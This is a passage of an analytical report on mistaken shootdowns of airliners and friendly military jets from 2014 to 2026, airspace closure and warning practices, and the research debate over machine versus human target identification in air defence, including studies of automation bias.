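Ten metres is also very close for a coincidence. Even at 200 knots, an airliner moves about 100 metres a second. Two missiles aimed at a drone could have exploded one after the other within ten metres of the airliner only if the drone was almost alongside it. A Pantsir missile has no seeker, so it cannot find a new target itself. The launcher tracks the target and steers the missile by radio. If the reported fragment was genuine, the launcher was therefore probably tracking the airliner when the missiles arrived.

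This makes a stray missile less likely, but it doesn't prove that a person took the airliner for a drone. The launcher's tracking equipment might have locked on to a drone and then switched to the airliner. Putin's phrase "technical failures" could describe this. The inference also depends on Putin's estimate of the distance and on an unnamed official's account of the fragment. The interim report's phrase "warhead elements" fits badly with Putin's emphasis on missile debris, but a missile that destroys itself may also scatter pieces of its warhead.

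Before Putin spoke, the Azerbaijani news website Minval had published a third account. It said it had received an anonymous letter with audio clips and a statement attributed to a Russian air defence captain. According to Euronews' *New evidence suggests Russian forces shot down Azerbaijan Airlines Flight 8243*, the captain supposedly authorised the strike on direct orders from Russia's defence ministry, and the material described deficiencies in the communications equipment. If this is true, the launcher crew may have relied on somebody else's identification and might have had trouble questioning it. But nobody has verified the letter, and we could not tell from an order to fire what those who gave it thought the target was.

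The ten metres still make a mistaken identification likelier than a stray missile, though the error could have been a person's or a machine's.

Russia's Investigative Committee told Azerbaijan in December 2025 that it had closed its criminal case. By the end of April 2026 the two governments had settled the dispute, including compensation, and attributed the crash to an "unintentional action by the air defense system", according to Caucasian Knot's *Kazakhstan's Ministry of Transport has not closed its investigation* (2026). That wording could cover a misidentification, a stray missile or an accidental launch.

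The settlement does not bind Kazakhstan's investigators. The transport ministry said the final report would give the causes (APA, *Kazakhstan's Ministry of Transport publishes interim report on AZAL plane crash*, 2025), and in May 2026 it confirmed that work was continuing. It does not appear to have published the final report by early December 2026.

### USS Gettysburg, December 2024

The targets in the next three cases were friendly military jets. These cases are useful comparisons because such jets carry encrypted IFF and share radio networks with the defenders, so they should be easier to recognise than airliners.

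Late on 21 December 2024 (Greenwich time), the American cruiser Gettysburg fired two missiles at F/A-18 jets returning to the aircraft carrier Harry S. Truman in the Red Sea. The first destroyed a jet whose two crew members had just ejected. The second passed one or two aircraft lengths behind another jet. The ship also targeted a third jet but did not fire, according to Air Force Times' *Five minutes of chaos* (2025), which draws on the Navy's investigation.

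The Truman's aircraft had attacked the Houthis, an Iranian-backed movement in Yemen, that evening. The Houthis replied with drones and cruise missiles sooner than the Americans expected, and commanders diverted some of the strike jets to defend the ships. This surprised the Gettysburg's captain, who telephoned his superiors about it. As the jets came back, his crew believed that all friendly aircraft had landed, so they would have had to take the remaining tracks for something else.

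The two jets' tracks were labelled "unknown" instead of "friendly", and the crew took them for anti-ship cruise missiles. IFF should have prevented this, but it had been failing for weeks. TWZ's *How USS Gettysburg Ended Up Shooting Down A Navy F/A-18 Super Hornet* lists out-of-date replies, missing replies and replies that the system did not match to the right tracks. The sailors on duty didn't know it was not working. Link 16, the data network on which American ships and aircraft share their positions, had also been down for about three hours that evening. The crew had reduced the ship's radar coverage while its helicopter landed, and a radar plane overhead had problems with its radar.

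People elsewhere in the strike group had better information. At 23:25Z a military lawyer on the admiral's staff noticed friendly symbols on what others had identified as a cruise missile. Someone then called over the radio, "Stop shooting at us." The staff's watch officer took almost five minutes to order a ceasefire. An immediate order might have come too late for the second jet, since both launches took place within about a minute, but the delay left other aircraft at risk.

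The investigators held the captain responsible, judging his decision wrong given all the information available to him. They also accepted that he had lost track of the situation and that his team could not help him recover. The Navy removed him from command in January 2025. The Gettysburg had operated with the rest of the group on only seven of the 45 days before the shootdown.

U.S. Fleet Forces Command's *Navy releases Harry S. Truman Carrier Strike Group investigations* (2025) summarises the causes as too little training together, a lack of "forceful backup" on the cruiser, and poor cohesion in the group. It omits the faulty equipment, although Navy officials told reporters that the IFF software problem also affected other ships and that the Navy had spent more than $55 million correcting faults in Aegis.

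The crew of the Gettysburg trusted IFF data that was wrong or incomplete, whereas the Vincennes crew misreported correct data. Published accounts do not make clear whether a sailor or the computer first applied the label "unknown", but people made the decision to fire.

### Three F-15Es over Kuwait, March 2026

Three American F-15E jets went down over Kuwait just after 7 a.m. local time on 2 March 2026. All six crew members ejected safely. CENTCOM's *Three U.S. F-15s Involved in Friendly Fire Incident in Kuwait; Pilots Safe* (2026) blamed "Kuwaiti air defenses" and said that Iranian aircraft, missiles and drones were attacking at the time. Kuwait acknowledged the mistake.

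Two days later The Wall Street Journal, citing three people familiar with the initial reports, said that the pilot of one Kuwaiti F/A-18 had shot down all three jets while Iranian drones were entering the country. Many people had assumed that a missile battery on the ground had fired. TWZ could not confirm the Journal's account but considered it plausible in *Kuwaiti F/A-18 Hornet Responsible For Shooting Down Three USAF F-15E Strike Eagles* (2026). The damage to one jet and the survival of all six crew members suggested that the jets were hit by the smaller missiles that fighters carry. CENTCOM's wording does not exclude a fighter, since fighters are part of a country's air defences.

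In June, three men who said they were Iranian pilots told state television that they had caused the confusion by bombing an American base in Kuwait from two low-flying jets. Binnie reported their claim and noted that the account of the Kuwaiti fighter was still uncorroborated. CENTCOM had mentioned Iranian aircraft, which gives the claim some support. But they were speaking on state television in wartime and could not have known what a Kuwaiti pilot was thinking.

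If a fighter pilot did fire, the case gives less reason to share the Vincennes investigators' confidence in visual identification from another aircraft. A pilot can identify a target by sight only if he gets close enough to see it, and missiles let him fire from much further away. Nobody has said publicly whether this pilot saw the F-15Es, queried them by IFF or relied on a controller. The three losses may also have come from a single mistake, since a pilot who had misidentified the formation would have had little reason to check each jet separately.

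Kuwaiti forces shot the jets down by mistake. CENTCOM began investigating the cause, but neither country appears to have published its findings.

### An F-16 near the Strait of Hormuz, December 2026

On 4 December 2026 an American F-16 crashed near the coast of Oman after its pilot ejected. An uncrewed boat picked him up. Iran's Mehr news agency said Iran had shot the jet down, then withdrew the claim, and Iran's military blamed friendly fire, according to Arab News' *Iran’s military blames friendly fire for US F-16 crash* (2026).

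Two days later Central Command agreed with the Iranian military in a preliminary assessment. It said the pilot had ejected "due to incorrect targeting by another U.S. aircraft", after several Iranian drone and missile attacks on shipping and American forces. Slayton (2026) noted in *F-16 that crashed in Strait of Hormuz went down after ‘incorrect targeting’* that it was unclear whether anything had hit the jet directly. The pilot could have ejected to escape an approaching missile, as the first F/A-18 crew did in the Red Sea.

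According to press reports collected by D'Urso (2026) in *“Incorrect Targeting” Brought Down the F-16 in the Strait of Hormuz*, the other aircraft was also a fighter. One reporter said the F-16 had been flying in a pair but did not say whether the other jet in the pair had fired.

"Incorrect targeting" could mean that the pilot mistook the F-16 for an enemy, or that he aimed at a drone and endangered the F-16 by accident. The same two explanations are possible for the Azerbaijani crash. Central Command has not said who or what identified the target, and its full investigation continues.

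### Airliners in the 2026 Iran war

Iran and its allies have attacked airports, so defenders have often had to fire close to airliners. Katz (2026) reported in *Air Travel Emerges as Dangerous Front Line in Global Conflicts* that a Houthi missile killed at least 12 people at Riyadh's main airport in October 2026, and that missiles or falling interceptor debris have hit parked aircraft elsewhere. Debris can kill passengers even when the air defence crew has identified everything correctly.

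Controllers have tried to keep flights away from the firing. One flight from Mumbai to Dubai turned back towards India, turned round again and circled while crews intercepted missiles, according to Lokmat Times' *Mumbai-Dubai Flight Makes Rare Mid-Air Double Reverse After Missile Alert*. In May, airports in Dubai and Abu Dhabi put arriving flights into holding patterns, and some flights diverted or turned back, The Nightly's *Dubai Airport* reported. These changes kept passengers further from the missiles but took the aircraft off their planned routes and times. A launcher crew that recognises airliners by their routes and times therefore needs a controller to tell it about each change.

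None of these reports describes a crew mistaking an airliner for a drone or missile. That is weak evidence that it never happened, because a crew that corrected the mistake before firing would have had little reason to make it public.

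## Closing airspace and warning airlines, 2014 to 2026

Closing airspace keeps airliners out of range of air defences, so it protects passengers even when the people or machines identifying targets are unreliable. But it works only if someone with the power to close a route learns of the danger and acts in time.

### Who can close a route

Each state may ban or restrict flights over its own territory, but no other state can compel it to, according to ICAO's *Risk Assessment Manual for Civil Aircraft Operations Over or Near Conflict Zones* (2023). Nobody can close the airspace over the high seas, although the authorities running air traffic control there can declare danger areas. When the United States worried about aircraft approaching its ships in the Persian Gulf in 1987, it could warn pilots but had no power to close the air routes.

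A government can also tell its own airlines to stay out of another country's airspace. Britain has three levels of warning, from general advice to a ban.

Closures and warnings usually reach pilots as a notice to airmen, a short electronic message about a temporary hazard or change. It may close a route, limit how high or low aircraft can fly, or describe a danger. Most airlines use flight-planning software that collects the notices for a route, and the captain has to read them before departure. A notice that one government addresses to its own airlines may never reach a foreign crew on the same route.

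The government that can close a route may not be the one that knows about the danger. In July 2014 only Ukraine could close the airspace over its eastern regions, but the people who knew the Buk launcher's location were fighting against Ukraine. *Ukraine Warns Carriers to Avoid Russian Airspace* (Vasile, 2026) reports that in September 2026 President Volodymyr Zelensky warned airlines that Ukrainian drones would leave Russian airspace "effectively" closed. Ukraine knew what drones it was about to send, but only Russia could legally close the routes.

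### Ukraine's open airway in 2014

Ukraine lost at least 16 military aeroplanes and helicopters over the war zone between the end of April and 17 July 2014, according to SBS's *Ukraine 'should have closed airspace'*. China Daily (2015) reported that the government restricted flights from 1 July and raised the minimum height to 9.7 kilometres on 14 July. Between then and the shootdown of MH17 on 17 July, 61 airlines from 32 countries flew over the area.

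The Dutch Safety Board, an independent accident investigator, concluded that Ukraine had sufficient reason to close all the airspace over the east of the country as a precaution. Ukraine had restricted only the lower altitudes, for military reasons. On the day MH17 was shot down, 160 airliners crossed the area before Ukraine closed it, according to the board's *Buk surface-to-air missile system caused MH17 crash*. The board's chairman, Tjibbe Joustra, said nobody had thought civil aviation was at risk.

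Ukraine said it had not known that anyone was using anti-aircraft weapons there that could threaten airliners, according to Malaysiakini's *Ukraine defends not closing airspace where MH17 shot down*. That is hard to reconcile with statements by Ukrainian authorities, cited by the Dutch Safety Board, that long-range weapons had brought down two of the military aircraft. A height limit protects airliners only if the government knows the reach of every weapon below them, and by mid-July Ukraine had good reason to doubt that it knew this.

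The Dutch Safety Board made eleven recommendations, including some that asked states at war to do more to keep their airspace safe and encouraged countries to share what they knew. It later acknowledged in *Following up the recommendations in the MH17 report takes time* that progress was slow.

### Iran's decision in January 2020

Iran's armed forces had rated the risk to flights leaving Tehran as low, and protected them only by requiring military clearance before engine start. Iran sent airlines no notice of the danger, although it had issued notices for military exercises.

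The Government of Canada reconstructed who warned whom after Iran fired its missiles at the bases in Iraq at about 02:00.

| Tehran time | Event | Time since the missile launch |
|---|---|---|
| 02:27 | An Iranian news agency reports the launch | 27 minutes |
| 03:40 | The United States bans its airlines from Tehran's airspace | 1 hour 40 minutes |
| 05:15 | Iranian controllers stop using four routes near Iraq, without a notice | 3 hours 15 minutes |
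| 05:22 | The US aviation regulator announces its restrictions on Twitter | 3 hours 22 minutes |
| 06:14 | A missile hits flight 752 | 4 hours 14 minutes |
| 09:19 | Iran issues its first notice, about traffic across the Iraqi border | 7 hours 19 minutes |
| 19:05 | Ukraine bans its airlines from Iran and Iraq | 17 hours 5 minutes |

The Federal Aviation Administration, the American regulator, warned of "the potential for miscalculation or misidentification" in a flight ban issued two and a half hours before the shootdown. But the ban applied only to American airlines, and Ukraine's aviation authority was not on the distribution list.

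Iranian investigators argued that Ukraine International should have followed the news on social media. This was a reasonable criticism, since Iranian media had reported the attack nearly four hours before take-off. But the investigators accepted that no other airline had restricted its departures from Tehran that day, and only Iran knew that it had placed missile launchers near the airport.

Closing the airport would have meant delaying or diverting only about two dozen flights. According to the Canadian team's lists, 15 airliners landed there between the missile launch and the shootdown, and nine took off, including flight 752.

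*Mistaken Identity* (Werfelman, 2021) reports that Iran's investigators concluded that ineffective risk management had "failed to protect the flight safety". Yet when the Iranian military repeated its risk assessment with the actual events included, it again found that flight 752 had been safe to fly without further precautions. Because the loss of the aircraft did not change the result, the assessment was not a useful measure of the danger. Flights from the airport resumed at 07:49, about an hour and a half after the crash, and Iran has not said whether anyone reassessed the risk first.

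### Why governments leave routes open

A state that closes its airspace loses the fees airlines pay to cross it. The closure also strands travellers and amounts to a public admission that the government cannot guarantee their safety. A sudden closure can warn an enemy that an attack is coming.

Hassan Rezaeifar, who led Iran's investigation at the time, gave this last reason in a recorded conversation with a victim's relative, saying that closing Tehran's airspace could have tipped off the Americans about the missile attack. But this cannot explain why Iran kept the airspace open after the missiles had landed. It is also not very convincing for the hours before the attack, because Iranian officials had told Iraq about it in advance and expected the Americans to find out.

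The Government of Canada's team considered two other theories about why Iran left its airspace open. Iran may have feared that a closure would prompt people to move their money abroad, but the team could not determine whether this was a factor. The team also found nothing to confirm the theory that Iran wanted airliners in the sky to deter an American attack. General Hajizadeh said his forces had asked officials to ground all flights, but the team found no support for this claim.

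Iran may simply have thought the risk was low. It defended the decision by saying it had managed its airspace safely throughout its eight-year war with Iraq. A government can easily draw that conclusion after keeping routes open through earlier crises without losing an airliner, but these accidents are so rare that a long safe record proves little.

### What ICAO, Canada and Europe changed

ICAO set up a task force within weeks of the loss of MH17. In 2015 ICAO launched a central website where states could post warnings about conflict zones. States posted less and less, and ICAO shut the site two years later after a survey found that airlines were getting the information elsewhere. *Assessing the Risk*, by the flight operators' association OPSGROUP, says states still often do not share their information, or do not share it very well.

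After the loss of flight 752, Canada started the Safer Skies initiative to develop common practices for warning airlines and restricting airspace. Its consultative committee includes governments, airlines, pilots and controllers. In 2023 its members did not include Russia, Ukraine, Iran or any Gulf state. The committee could therefore improve the advice, but it had little influence over the governments most likely to need it.

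The initiative contributed to the 2023 edition of ICAO's manual, according to ICAO's *Updated guidance to States on flights over or near conflict zones* (2023). ICAO counts an area as a conflict zone even before any fighting, if armed forces there are on heightened alert. Under its guidance, officials should consider closing the airspace temporarily when a situation changes faster than they can assess it, and do the assessment afterwards. This would have been good advice for Iranian officials in 2020, but "should consider" leaves the decision to the state. The Dutch Safety Board's *Safe flight routes* (2021) had called for international rules on when a state must close its airspace.

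The manual concentrates on missiles that can reach cruising height and does not cover the risk from shorter-range missiles at lower altitudes, including during take-off and landing. A Tor, one of these shorter-range missiles, hit flight 752 shortly after take-off.

ICAO requires airlines to make their own risk assessment before flying near a conflict, even if no government has restricted the route. One method in the manual is to score likelihood, consequences and vulnerability from 1 to 10 each and add the scores. A total above 25.5 is "high", and one from 19.6 to 25.5 is "medium-high". If an airline scores a missile strike 10 for consequences, 10 for vulnerability and 2 for likelihood, the total is 22, or medium-high. Even with the other two scores at their maximum, likelihood would have to reach 6 for the risk to be high.

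This method suits deliberate attacks better than mistakes, because it bases likelihood partly on the attacker's intentions. A missile crew with no wish to harm an airliner could score very low, even when it was likely to misidentify one. ICAO tries to correct for this by telling assessors to give catastrophic outcomes extra weight and not to treat low likelihood as a reason for delay. It also lists warning signs of a mistaken attack, such as military transports near airliners' cruising heights, poorly trained missile crews and a government that has lost control of territory. Eastern Ukraine in July 2014 had at least the first and last of these, though ICAO compiled the list with that case in mind.

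The Dutch Safety Board found the same weakness in practice. Airlines kept flying over Iran in early January 2020 because they thought a missile strike was unlikely, even though it would be catastrophic. The board also wrote in its summary that no country had advised its airlines to stay away, but that can only be true of the days before the American ban.

The European Union set up a system in 2016 to share intelligence and publish warnings through its aviation safety agency, EASA. On the day of the shootdown, EASA recommended avoiding Iraq. Two days later it rated the risk over Iran as high below about 25,000 feet, and on 17 January it published a formal bulletin. The Dutch Safety Board asked the EU to publish its bulletins faster. EASA can only advise, and its member states decide whether to forbid flights.

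### How quickly states have acted since

In 2021 the Dutch Safety Board concluded that states at war rarely close their airspace and that other governments still take too long to assess new information and publish advice. Ukraine did close its airspace to civil flights as Russia invaded in February 2022, after Russia had banned civil traffic over eastern Ukraine, according to the Associated Press' *Ukrainian airspace closed to civilian flights* (2022). The decision was easier than in 2014 because it was clear by then that both sides had long-range missiles.

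Nobody appears to have published a study of how quickly Russia restricted flights around Grozny in December 2024, or how quickly the Gulf states restricted flights in their region in 2026. Azerbaijan Airlines 8243 was trying to land at Grozny while drones were attacking the region, so any restrictions were too late or too weak to keep it away.

Much of the published advice on Gulf airspace has come from outside the region. In July 2026 EASA warned European airlines to avoid the airspace of the United Arab Emirates, Qatar and other parts of the Gulf (Gokulan 2026, *Flying via the UAE?*). After the attack on Riyadh's airport in October, France, Canada and Germany warned airlines about flying over all or large parts of Saudi Arabia, according to Katz. Airlines based elsewhere could still fly through the airspace these warnings covered.

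Insurers may stop such flights when governments do not. Most Western airlines already avoided Russia when Zelensky gave his warning, but Chinese, Turkish and Middle Eastern carriers still flew there. Corry (2026), in *Ukrainian president warns of Russian airspace dangers for airlines*, noted that insurers might withdraw cover, forcing airlines to suspend routes. That would protect passengers without any decision by Russia, though insurers have no access to military plans and may react only after a loss.

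### Giving launcher crews live flight data

If a state keeps its airspace open, ICAO wants it to arrange for military units to identify civil aircraft. The most direct way is to show air traffic control data on the launcher's screen. Controllers identify each airliner by matching its transponder's reply to a flight plan. Many airliners also broadcast their satellite-navigation position, which a simple receiver can pick up without revealing its own location. Either source would help a crew like the one that shot down MH17, whose launcher could identify only its own side's military aircraft.

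The launcher's computer would have to match each reported airliner with an object on its own radar. An airliner cruising at 480 knots covers about 2.5 kilometres in ten seconds, so if the report arrives late, the computer could match it with another aircraft nearby. The computer would also need the launcher's position and the direction it is facing.

Because the operator's radar was misaligned, flight data might not have saved flight 752. He would have seen the airliner's label to the southeast with no radar echo beneath it, and an unlabelled echo to the southwest, and could easily have concluded that the echo was not the airliner. Experts advising the Government of Canada thought that comparing directions with the command post would probably have exposed the misalignment. A computer could make the same comparison, especially if several airliners were all displaced by the same angle.

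Broadcast positions are unreliable wherever somebody is jamming satellite navigation. In September 2026, ICAO listed such interference among the growing threats to airliners, according to The New Voice of Ukraine's *ICAO revises conflict zone aviation safety guidance following Ukraine’s warning* (2026). Controllers' radar avoids this problem because it measures the position itself. An attacker could also broadcast an airliner's identity to get an air defence crew to hold fire. The data can be wrong even when nobody is interfering. On the morning of the shootdown, the tracking website Flightradar24 showed impossible right-angle turns by an airliner that had left Tehran about an hour before flight 752. The Canadian team blamed a fault in the software or the transponder.

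A broken link may be the most dangerous failure, because the crew might not notice it. The sailors on the USS Gettysburg did not know their IFF was failing when they fired at their own jets. A crew used to seeing every airliner labelled would also be more suspicious of an unlabelled track than a crew that had never had the data. The display should show when the data stopped arriving, and commanders should forbid crews to treat a missing label as evidence that an aircraft is hostile.

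### The price of closing the sky

A rough calculation suggests that Ukraine should have closed the whole area in 2014. If 160 airliners a day crossed it from late April to 17 July, there were about 13,000 flights, and a missile destroyed one of them. If a detour had cost $5,000 per flight, diverting them all would have cost about $65 million, or some $220,000 for each person killed on MH17. This relies on hindsight, because most closures would not prevent a shootdown. But even if only one in ten did, the cost would be about $2.2 million per life saved, which is still within the range that rich countries spend on transport safety.

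The case for closing airspace is much weaker in the Gulf in 2026. By the end of March, ICAO's council had condemned Iran for violating the airspace of seven countries, and closing all that airspace for months would have shut some of the world's busiest airports. The attack on Riyadh alone led airlines to cancel more than 1,000 flights. Katz reported that the attacks on Saudi airports had nearly closed one of the two main air corridors left between Europe and Asia. Detours burn more fuel and crowd the remaining routes, and an aircraft with an emergency may have to enter the closed area anyway.

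Closing the airspace only during attacks costs far less, and controllers in the Gulf have done nearly this by holding or diverting flights while air defence crews intercepted missiles. But it works only if the military tells controllers about an attack within minutes, and if aircraft already flying have enough fuel and somewhere safe to land.

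## The argument for machine identification and the experiments that test it, 2009 to 2026

Where governments leave routes open, a person or a machine still has to tell an airliner from an attacker. Ronald Arkin, a roboticist at the Georgia Institute of Technology, has argued since at least 2009 that machines could eventually do this kind of work better than people.

### What a machine would not feel

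Arkin argues in *The Case for Ethical Autonomy in Unmanned Systems* that machines could keep to the laws of war better than soldiers do, though he does not expect them to be perfect. A soldier who is unsure about a target may shoot first because waiting could get him killed. A robot does not need to protect itself, so its designers can make it hold fire when in doubt, and a commander can sacrifice it. It feels no fear or anger, and it could combine reports from many sensors faster than a person. Arkin adds that it need not be prone to scenario fulfilment, which he illustrates with Iran Air 655.

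Fear for one's own life explains some shootdowns better than others. The Patriot crew that hit the Tornado in 2003 believed a missile was coming for their radar. If they had been sitting a few miles from it, they could have waited a little longer and risked only equipment. On the Vincennes, a computer would have removed fear from the decision, but the ship's company would still have been at risk. Its programmers would have had to decide how strong the evidence of an attack must be before it fired, and requiring stronger evidence would have made the passengers safer at the sailors' expense.

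Arkin's point about scenario fulfilment is stronger, though expecting an attack is not a mistake in itself. Suppose an aircraft is behaving in a way that is 20 times as likely for an attacker as for an airliner. If there is one attacker for every 1,000 airliners, the odds that the aircraft is hostile are 20 to 1,000, or about 2 per cent. If intelligence reports suggest one attacker for every ten airliners, the odds rise to two to one, or 67 per cent. A well-designed program would make this calculation, so, like a crew, it would be readier to fire during an alert. If the intelligence was wrong, the program's estimate would be wrong too. But expecting an attack would not make it misread a height of 12,000 feet as 7,000, which would fit an attack better.

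Software can also contain its programmers' expectations, as Patriot's very broad criteria for anti-radiation missiles did.

Little of Arkin's evidence about human failings concerns mistaken identification. He cites a 2006 survey in which about 10 per cent of American soldiers and marines in Iraq reported mistreating civilians, and 17 per cent thought they should treat all civilians as insurgents. A machine without anger might well behave better. But the crews that destroyed airliners seem to have sincerely mistaken them for something else, and Arkin's only example of that kind of error is the Vincennes. He also lists better target discrimination among the "daunting problems" still to be solved, so he was describing an ability he hoped machines would acquire.

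*An Ethical Governor for Constraining Lethal Action in an Autonomous System* (Arkin, Ulam and Duncan, 2009) formally describes one safeguard his laboratory designed, the governor. If the robot proposes a shot outside the set of responses its designers have defined as ethically permissible, the governor blocks it, notifies the planning software so it can replan, and advises the operator of the possible violation. This could stop a machine from firing at something it had correctly identified as an airliner. But if the system had mislabelled the airliner as a cruise missile, the governor would probably allow the shot, because the rules permit shooting down missiles.

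### Attacks too fast for a person

The argument from speed is that an attack can leave a crew too little time to decide, however wise or calm they are. If a missile skimming the sea at 600 metres a second comes over a ship's radar horizon 25 kilometres away, it will arrive in about 42 seconds. If the ship's own missile flies at the same speed and has to meet the attacker at least 5 kilometres out, the crew must launch within 25 seconds. To leave time for a second shot if the first misses, they must launch within about eight. If several missiles arrive together, the crew cannot consider each one separately. This is why even Hawley, the army psychologist who had spent years warning about Patriot's automatic mode, wanted to keep it for large volleys of ballistic missiles.

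Letting a machine fire by itself at very fast attacks is the least worrying case for airliners, because no airliner now in service flies at anything near 600 metres a second. A machine that could fire by itself only at objects faster than, say, 400 metres a second would not endanger an airliner as long as it measured the speed correctly. Patriot's false missile tracks in Iraq are a reason not to assume that the measurement will always be correct.

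Slower weapons are harder to distinguish from airliners. Many cruise missiles fly at about the speed of an airliner, so speed alone would not have corrected the operator who mistook flight 752 for one near Tehran and shot it down. But a single cruise missile flying at 250 metres a second takes 100 seconds to cover 25 kilometres, which may be enough time to consult another radar or a controller. There would not be enough time if several missiles arrived together or one appeared much closer. The case for automatic fire is therefore strongest when the targets are fast or numerous, while the danger to airliners is greatest when the targets are slow. An attack that mixes drones and missiles can involve both conditions at once.

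In a March 2018 paper quoted in the Congressional Research Service's *Defense Primer* (2026), the US government argued more broadly that automated identification and engagement can make attacks more accurate and reduce the risk to civilians. Better aim can spare people near a target, but it does not help people in an airliner that the defenders have chosen as the target. For them, the claim depends entirely on better identification.

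### What automation leaves to the operator

In *Meaning-less Human Control* (2021), the international relations scholars Ingvild Bode and Tom Watts studied how automation had already affected the people who supervise it. They catalogued the automated features of 28 air defence systems, then looked closely at the systems involved in four sets of mistakes: Iran Air 655, MH17, flight 752 and the Patriot shootdowns.

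Bode and Watts concluded that human control over particular decisions to fire had often become meaningless. The systems work too fast, and do things too complex, for an operator to really deliberate. As designers have automated more tasks, operators have also gone from controlling the system to watching it. Bode and Watts describe the roles that remain as "minimal but impossibly complex".

Bode and Watts propose three conditions for real control. An operator must understand how the system chooses targets, including its known weaknesses, must know enough about the surrounding situation, and must be able to question the machine's choice instead of simply trusting it. The operator should also be able to call off an attack. They want international law to make these conditions a limit on the development of autonomous weapons, and they warn that training is necessary but not enough.

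The conditions are useful because an investigator can compare them with what a real crew knew. The Patriot crews of 2003 did not meet the first, because they had never been taught that the computer could misclassify an aircraft as a missile. They had little chance of meeting the second when their batteries were cut off from information about the wider airspace.

But Bode and Watts's broader claim, that automation has eroded control, fits some of their cases much better than others. It fits Patriot well, but on the Vincennes people did nearly all the identifying. The Buk crew in Ukraine could not tell an airliner from a bomber because their launcher gave them so little information. A data link to air traffic control would have added automation and improved their understanding. So a crew can fail the second condition because of too little automation as well as too much.

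Another limitation is that Bode and Watts chose systems that had hit the wrong aircraft, so they could show how control breaks down but not how often. Patriot crews in Iraq evidently let many false tracks pass without firing, but a study of accidents leaves out such successes. Other writers have blamed automation with even less evidence. Three days after Kuwaiti forces shot down three American F-15Es in March 2026, New Lines Magazine's *A 'Friendly Fire' Incident in Kuwait Points to the Peril of AI* (2026) presented the losses as a warning about AI, although nobody had established the cause. If a Kuwaiti fighter pilot fired, as The Wall Street Journal reported, AI may have had nothing to do with it.

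Bode and Watts have a good answer to the complaint about their cases. They are trying to explain accidents, but they also fear that militaries have quietly come to accept a very small human role as normal. At least 89 militaries use air defence systems. The campaign group Article 36 introduced the phrase "meaningful human control" in 2013, and diplomats have since debated it at the United Nations. If diplomats adopt the phrase and accept current air defence practice as an example of it, a treaty could approve systems whose operators have no real chance to object.

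A supporter of automation can accept all this and conclude the opposite, that if people cannot use their few seconds well, perhaps they should not make the decision. I think neither conclusion is right for every target.

An operator who has eight seconds to respond to a missile can do little more than accept the system's recommendation, but when a lone aircraft is climbing away from an airport, there is often time to give the operator better information and let him use it.

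### Who answers for a machine's mistake

Suppose a computer mistakes an airliner for a missile and fires. The operator did not choose the target, the commander switched on a system that had passed its tests, and the programmers wrote criteria that the military approved years earlier, perhaps with a different war in mind. Each can plausibly blame the others, and punishing the machine would be pointless. Critics of autonomous weapons see this as a reason not to let machines decide whom to kill.

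The difficulty can arise even when a person approves the original target. Just Security's *The Pentagon’s Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don’t Need an Overhaul* gives the hypothetical example of a brigade that sends a swarm of drones against a formation of tanks, which scatters before the drones arrive. If the drones then search for individual tanks and their strikes violate the laws of war, it is unclear whether the commander who approved the attack on the formation is responsible for those strikes.

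*Responsibility and Lethality for Unmanned Systems* (Arkin, Wagner and Duncan, 2009) describes a prototype program for assigning responsibility before a mission starts. This would give investigators somebody to question afterwards, but it might be unfair to that person, who could be accepting the blame for a fault that the system's designers had missed.

A better reply is that responsibility has rarely been clear when people fired. The US armed forces disciplined nobody for Iran Air 655 or for the Patriot missile that killed Lieutenant White, and none of the three men convicted over MH17 had fired the missile.

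The European Court of Human Rights held Russia responsible for the downing of MH17 without deciding whether a soldier or a separatist had launched the missile, so a court could probably also hold a state responsible for a launcher that fired automatically. Criminal guilt would be harder to establish, because it usually depends on what a particular person knew or intended. Automatic firing would also remove the operator, who has a reason to check again before firing if he expects to answer for a mistake.

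*Robots and Respect*, an essay that follows two rounds of debate between Arkin and his critics, considers whether autonomous weapons would be wrong even if they made fewer mistakes. It finds the theoretical case for calling them evil in themselves weaker than critics have sometimes claimed, but strong enough to support a ban. Better software could not answer this objection. It has less force against a system meant to shoot down missiles and drones, which have nobody aboard, but it applies again if the system hits an airliner.

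### Nine countries, ten aircraft each

Both sides make assumptions about how people treat a machine's advice. In *Bending the Automation Bias Curve*, Horowitz and Kahn (2023) tested this with about 9,000 adults, roughly 1,000 each in the United States, Russia, China, France, Australia, Japan, South Korea, Sweden and the United Kingdom.

Participants used a set of identifying features to decide whether an aircraft belonged to their own country's military or an adversary's. They practised on five unobscured aircraft, with no time limit, and learned after each one whether they were right. In the ten test rounds that followed, they had 10 or 7 seconds for each aircraft, and its features were partly or completely hidden. After they answered, a supposed team member usually suggested an identification, and they could change their answer.

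The researchers randomly varied whether the adviser was a human analyst or an AI algorithm, and whether the advice was correct. They also varied whether the adviser had "undergone extensive testing and training" or was still being tested and trained. In about one in nine rounds, participants received no advice and had to keep their first answer.

Participants changed their answers in 23 per cent of the rounds with advice, but this understates how readily they gave way to it. There were only two possible answers and the advice was right about half the time, so it must have contradicted participants in about half the rounds, however accurate their first guesses were. If they changed their answers only when the advice contradicted them, they did so in about 46 per cent of disagreements.

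Their likelihood of changing an answer after the algorithm's advice varied with their familiarity with AI. The estimated chance was 19 per cent for the least familiar, peaked at 29 per cent for people in between, and fell to 22 per cent for the most familiar. Horowitz and Kahn argue that people who know nothing about AI distrust it, those who know a little trust it too much, and those who know more recognise its limits. A broader index of knowledge, familiarity and experience produced a similar but flatter curve, which rose from 20 per cent to 25 per cent and then fell to 16 per cent.

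People changed their answers most often for the human analyst when the adviser was well tested and trained, but more often for the algorithm when the adviser was still in training. Automation bias may therefore be partly a general willingness to defer to a confident source, much like the trust that the air-warfare adviser on the Vincennes placed in his colleagues.

People were only about 1.7 percentage points more likely to change their answers when the algorithm was described as well tested than when it was described as still in training. Making the aircraft harder to identify had about twice that effect.

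This is mildly discouraging for designers who hope to prevent errors by having a computer display its uncertainty. But the experiment did not test such a display, and a figure such as "missile, 60 per cent" beside a particular track might influence people more than a general remark about training. The figure would also have to account for the base rate, or a display designed for a heavy attack could badly mislead crews once the attack was over.

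### What the experiments leave out

Horowitz and Kahn measured whether people followed advice, not whether following it was a mistake. In practice trials, with clear pictures and unlimited time, participants averaged 2.65 correct answers out of five, when guessing would have given 2.5. Many of them therefore had little reason to trust their own judgement over an adviser's. They also could not know that the advice was right only half the time, which is no better than guessing on a question with two answers. A real identification aid should be right much more often, so deferring to it will often be sensible.

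The researchers also had no working algorithm to evaluate. They decided in advance when the adviser would be right, so the results cannot show whether a computer would identify aircraft better than a crew.

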